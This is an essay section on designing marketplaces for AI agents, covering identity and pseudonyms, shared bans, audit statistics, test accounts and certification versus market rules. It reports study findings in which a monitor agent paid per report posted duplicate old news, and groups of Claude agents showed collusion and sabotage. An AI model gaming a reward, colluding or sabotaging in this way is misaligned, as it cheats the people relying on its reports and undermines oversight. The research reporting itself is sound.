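A marketplace has to decide whether to attach a lasting identity to each agent or to the person or company behind it. One developer may run a hundred agents for good reasons, but a record attached to each agent is useless if the developer can retire the agent and launch a copy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider registering every agent that makes contracts to a person or company that is legally accountable for all its actions. They point out that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an agent told vaguely to make money may well cause such harm. As an alternative, they discuss letting agents be sued in their own name. Each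 agent would then need assets that a court could seize, which in practice is close to a compulsory bond.

They also ask how long a record should last. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent for years after an accidental breach. If records never expire, customers may favour a few agents with long, good histories, and good newcomers will struggle. If records expire too soon, exploiters can just wait for their bad ones to disappear.

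Lasting names also reduce privacy. A developer may not want competitors to see every job it has taken, and one in a repressive country may have good reason to hide its identity. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A supplier could prove that it had passed an identity check without giving its name. But they also recommend using these proofs to prevent others from linking an agent's activities over time, and a marketplace needs those links to build up a record of the agent's behavior.

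Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular market and never issues a replacement. Other people can see what the pseudonym has done, but not who is behind it. The intermediary must be able to tell whether an applicant is new. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems that check this by scanning people's eyes or asking trusted users to vouch for them. These checks are designed for people, but many suppliers are companies, and a determined exploiter can pay other people to register.

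A marketplace could require more proof from agents that could do more harm. It could accept a disposable name from an agent that translates menus, but require an accountable owner for one that handles passwords or payments. Careful small suppliers would still find it harder to qualify for the riskier work, but they could build a record on low-risk work first.

### Should every marketplace have the same rules?

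If only one marketplace is strict, exploiters may just move to one with weaker rules, as happened when brokers with bad records kept selling insurance. If all marketplaces adopted the same minimum rules, a banned supplier could not easily move to another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators might withdraw the credentials of agents that break the rules, and could even make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

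Common rules could make the strictest marketplace look worse. In the earlier example, all 20 exploiters left the strict market for a neighbour with no rule. If the neighbour had adopted the same rule, some would have stayed, and the share of exploiters in the strict market would have been higher, even if fewer people were cheated overall. An operator that cares mainly about its own statistics therefore has little reason to help its neighbours improve.

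Shared bans also spread mistakes. Suppose an honest supplier lists its agent in ten marketplaces, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly banning it. If each marketplace enforces only its own bans, one mistake removes the agent from one marketplace. If they all enforce each other's bans, and their mistakes are independent, the agent has an 18% chance of being removed from all ten.

Whoever runs a shared system has a great deal of power and could set the requirements so high that only large, established suppliers can meet them, much as Leland expected professions to do. Mittal warns that testing could become centralised, and says it is hard to spread the work among many testers without again creating one body that everyone has to trust. Tomašev and colleagues worry instead that each company could build a closed marketplace, leaving agents from different companies unable to deal with one another.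 They recommend open technical standards that no single company controls.

Marketplaces could reduce the danger by sharing evidence instead of verdicts. They could agree on how to identify a supplier, what it must disclose and how to report serious incidents, but each would still decide whom to ban. An exploiter would find it harder to hide its past, and an honest supplier misjudged by one marketplace could explain itself to another. Some marketplaces would probably ignore the evidence, so this would let more exploiters through than a common blacklist.

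### Measuring the mix

To find out whether any of these remedies has reduced the share of exploiters, an operator needs to identify the honest suppliers without relying on its own bans and complaints, and then track which suppliers leave. Bans and complaints are not a reliable measure because both depend on how well the operator detects cheating.

Auditors could thoroughly examine a random sample of suppliers, including those nobody has complained about, and sort them into honest participants and exploiters. The operator would then compare how fast the two groups leave after a rule changes. The sample has to be large. If auditors examine 1,000 suppliers and find 50 exploiters, and five of those leave within six months, their true exit rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. Auditors can narrow the range by examining extra suppliers with warning signs and adjusting the estimate to account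 for the oversampling.

Even a low error rate in the audit can make a large share of its adverse findings wrong. If auditors correctly identify all 50 exploiters but misjudge 2% of the 950 honest suppliers, 19 of the 69 suppliers they label as exploiters, or 28%, will be honest. A second auditor should therefore check every adverse finding.

An operator can keep old copies of listings and have auditors judge them later, without telling the auditors which suppliers have since left. In a study of Wikipedia's newcomers, researchers similarly judged old edits with the dates hidden. But an operator can't leave a known password thief in place just to see how long it stays.

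Test accounts can measure wrongful penalties more directly. The operator, or preferably an outside researcher, publishes harmless agents that follow every rule and counts how many the marketplace warns or removes. If it penalises 20 out of 400, the rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. To show that a reform had halved the rate, the researcher would need roughly 900 test accounts before it and 900 after. The test agents should resemble the work of real small developers, with odd code and imperfect English, because scanners may be more likely to approve a polished corporate listing.

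Harmless imitations of malicious agents can measure the detection rate in the same way. Neither kind of test account can show whether a real supplier would leave after a penalty.

Finished applications don't show how many honest suppliers gave up on joining, so the operator needs an experiment to find out. Suppose it randomly gives half of 2,000 applicants a short form and half a long one. Of the 1,000 with the short form, 600 finish, and later audits find 30 exploiters among them. Of the 1,000 with the long form, 450 finish, including 27 exploiters. The extra questions have kept out 3 exploiters and 147 honest suppliers, raising the share of exploiters among those who finish from 5% to 6%.

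This experiment also misses people who give up before applying. The operator could look for developers who publish similar tools elsewhere and ask why they don't list them on the marketplace. It could also introduce a rule in some randomly chosen product categories before others and compare the number of new suppliers. Testing whole categories also captures what happens when buyers respond to a change in the mix of suppliers.

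### Certify the agents or change the market?

Tests and licences concern the individual agent, while bonds, appeals and refunds are rules of the market. Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention.

Certification could help because many failures start with an agent that is bad at its job, and an operator can fix or exclude that agent without rebuilding the market. Hadfield and Koh expect that some agents may need the equivalent of a professional licence to work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Certification might also screen out agents that tend to fix prices with one another.

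In *The Market Is the Reward*, a position paper on finance, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused too much on agents and treated markets as fixed. An agent that learns from its profits learns to do whatever the market's rules reward. They also point out that in Akerlof's theory, a market collapses because buyers reason correctly about hidden quality. More capable buying agents could therefore make some markets shrink faster, unless the rules also reveal which sellers are good.

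One illustration is a simulated market where traders bet on whether datasets would be released on time. A monitor collected evidence for the traders and for the people who settled the bets. When the market paid the monitor for each report, the monitor posted many repeats of old news, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market. An agent marketplace that pays for reports of malicious add-ons could have the same problem with duplicates.

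The payment rule also changed how much a better agent was worth. With payment for new evidence, people represented by Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku. With payment per report, the gap was only 2.9, which could have been due to chance. Certifying Sonnet as the better trader would therefore have been useful under the first rule but perhaps worthless under the second.

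This pilot used six simulated markets with Claude agents, and the researchers chose the other settings themselves. One of its results also shows how hard it is to design a market in advance. Processing trades in batches, instead of one at a time, turned slow traders' average loss into a gain when simple programs did the trading, but it no longer protected slow traders when Claude agents did.

If a marketplace tests agents one at a time, its certificates could also easily miss problems that arise when agents interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might combine into bad results for a group. Its experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

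Chen and colleagues don't reject certification. They write that the first live agent marketplaces already combine tests of agents with market rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. They cite Anthropic's *Project Swap* (Hitzig et al., 2026), in which employees in six offices told Claude what they liked to read and their agents then traded books for them.

The results of Project Swap don't clearly favour either side. The agents traded well, but after a five-minute chat an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on only 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. According to Chen and colleagues, this poor knowledge of tastes accounted for 85% of the gap between what the 201 participants got and the best they could have got. When Anthropic reran the market, the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did, which is a point in favour of assessing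 models. But the participants were colleagues giving away books, so the study can't show whether any rule would keep out exploiters.

Certification alone seems less able to keep honest participants and remove exploiters than rules about who pays for harm, who can appeal and what it costs to start again. Certification can show customers that an agent is competent, but an exploiter can use a competent agent to steal, or replace the agent after the test. The rules affect the exploiter's profit whichever agent it uses. But they depend on someone detecting the harm, and when an agent gives confident wrong answers, a test may be the only way to detect it.

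Chen and colleagues add that existing rules should stay wherever certified agents work well enough under them. To find those cases, they propose changing the rules while keeping the agents' abilities the same, and repeating the comparison with different mixtures of people and AI. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as a fleet of delivery vehicles in one city, where a badly designed rule would do limited damage.
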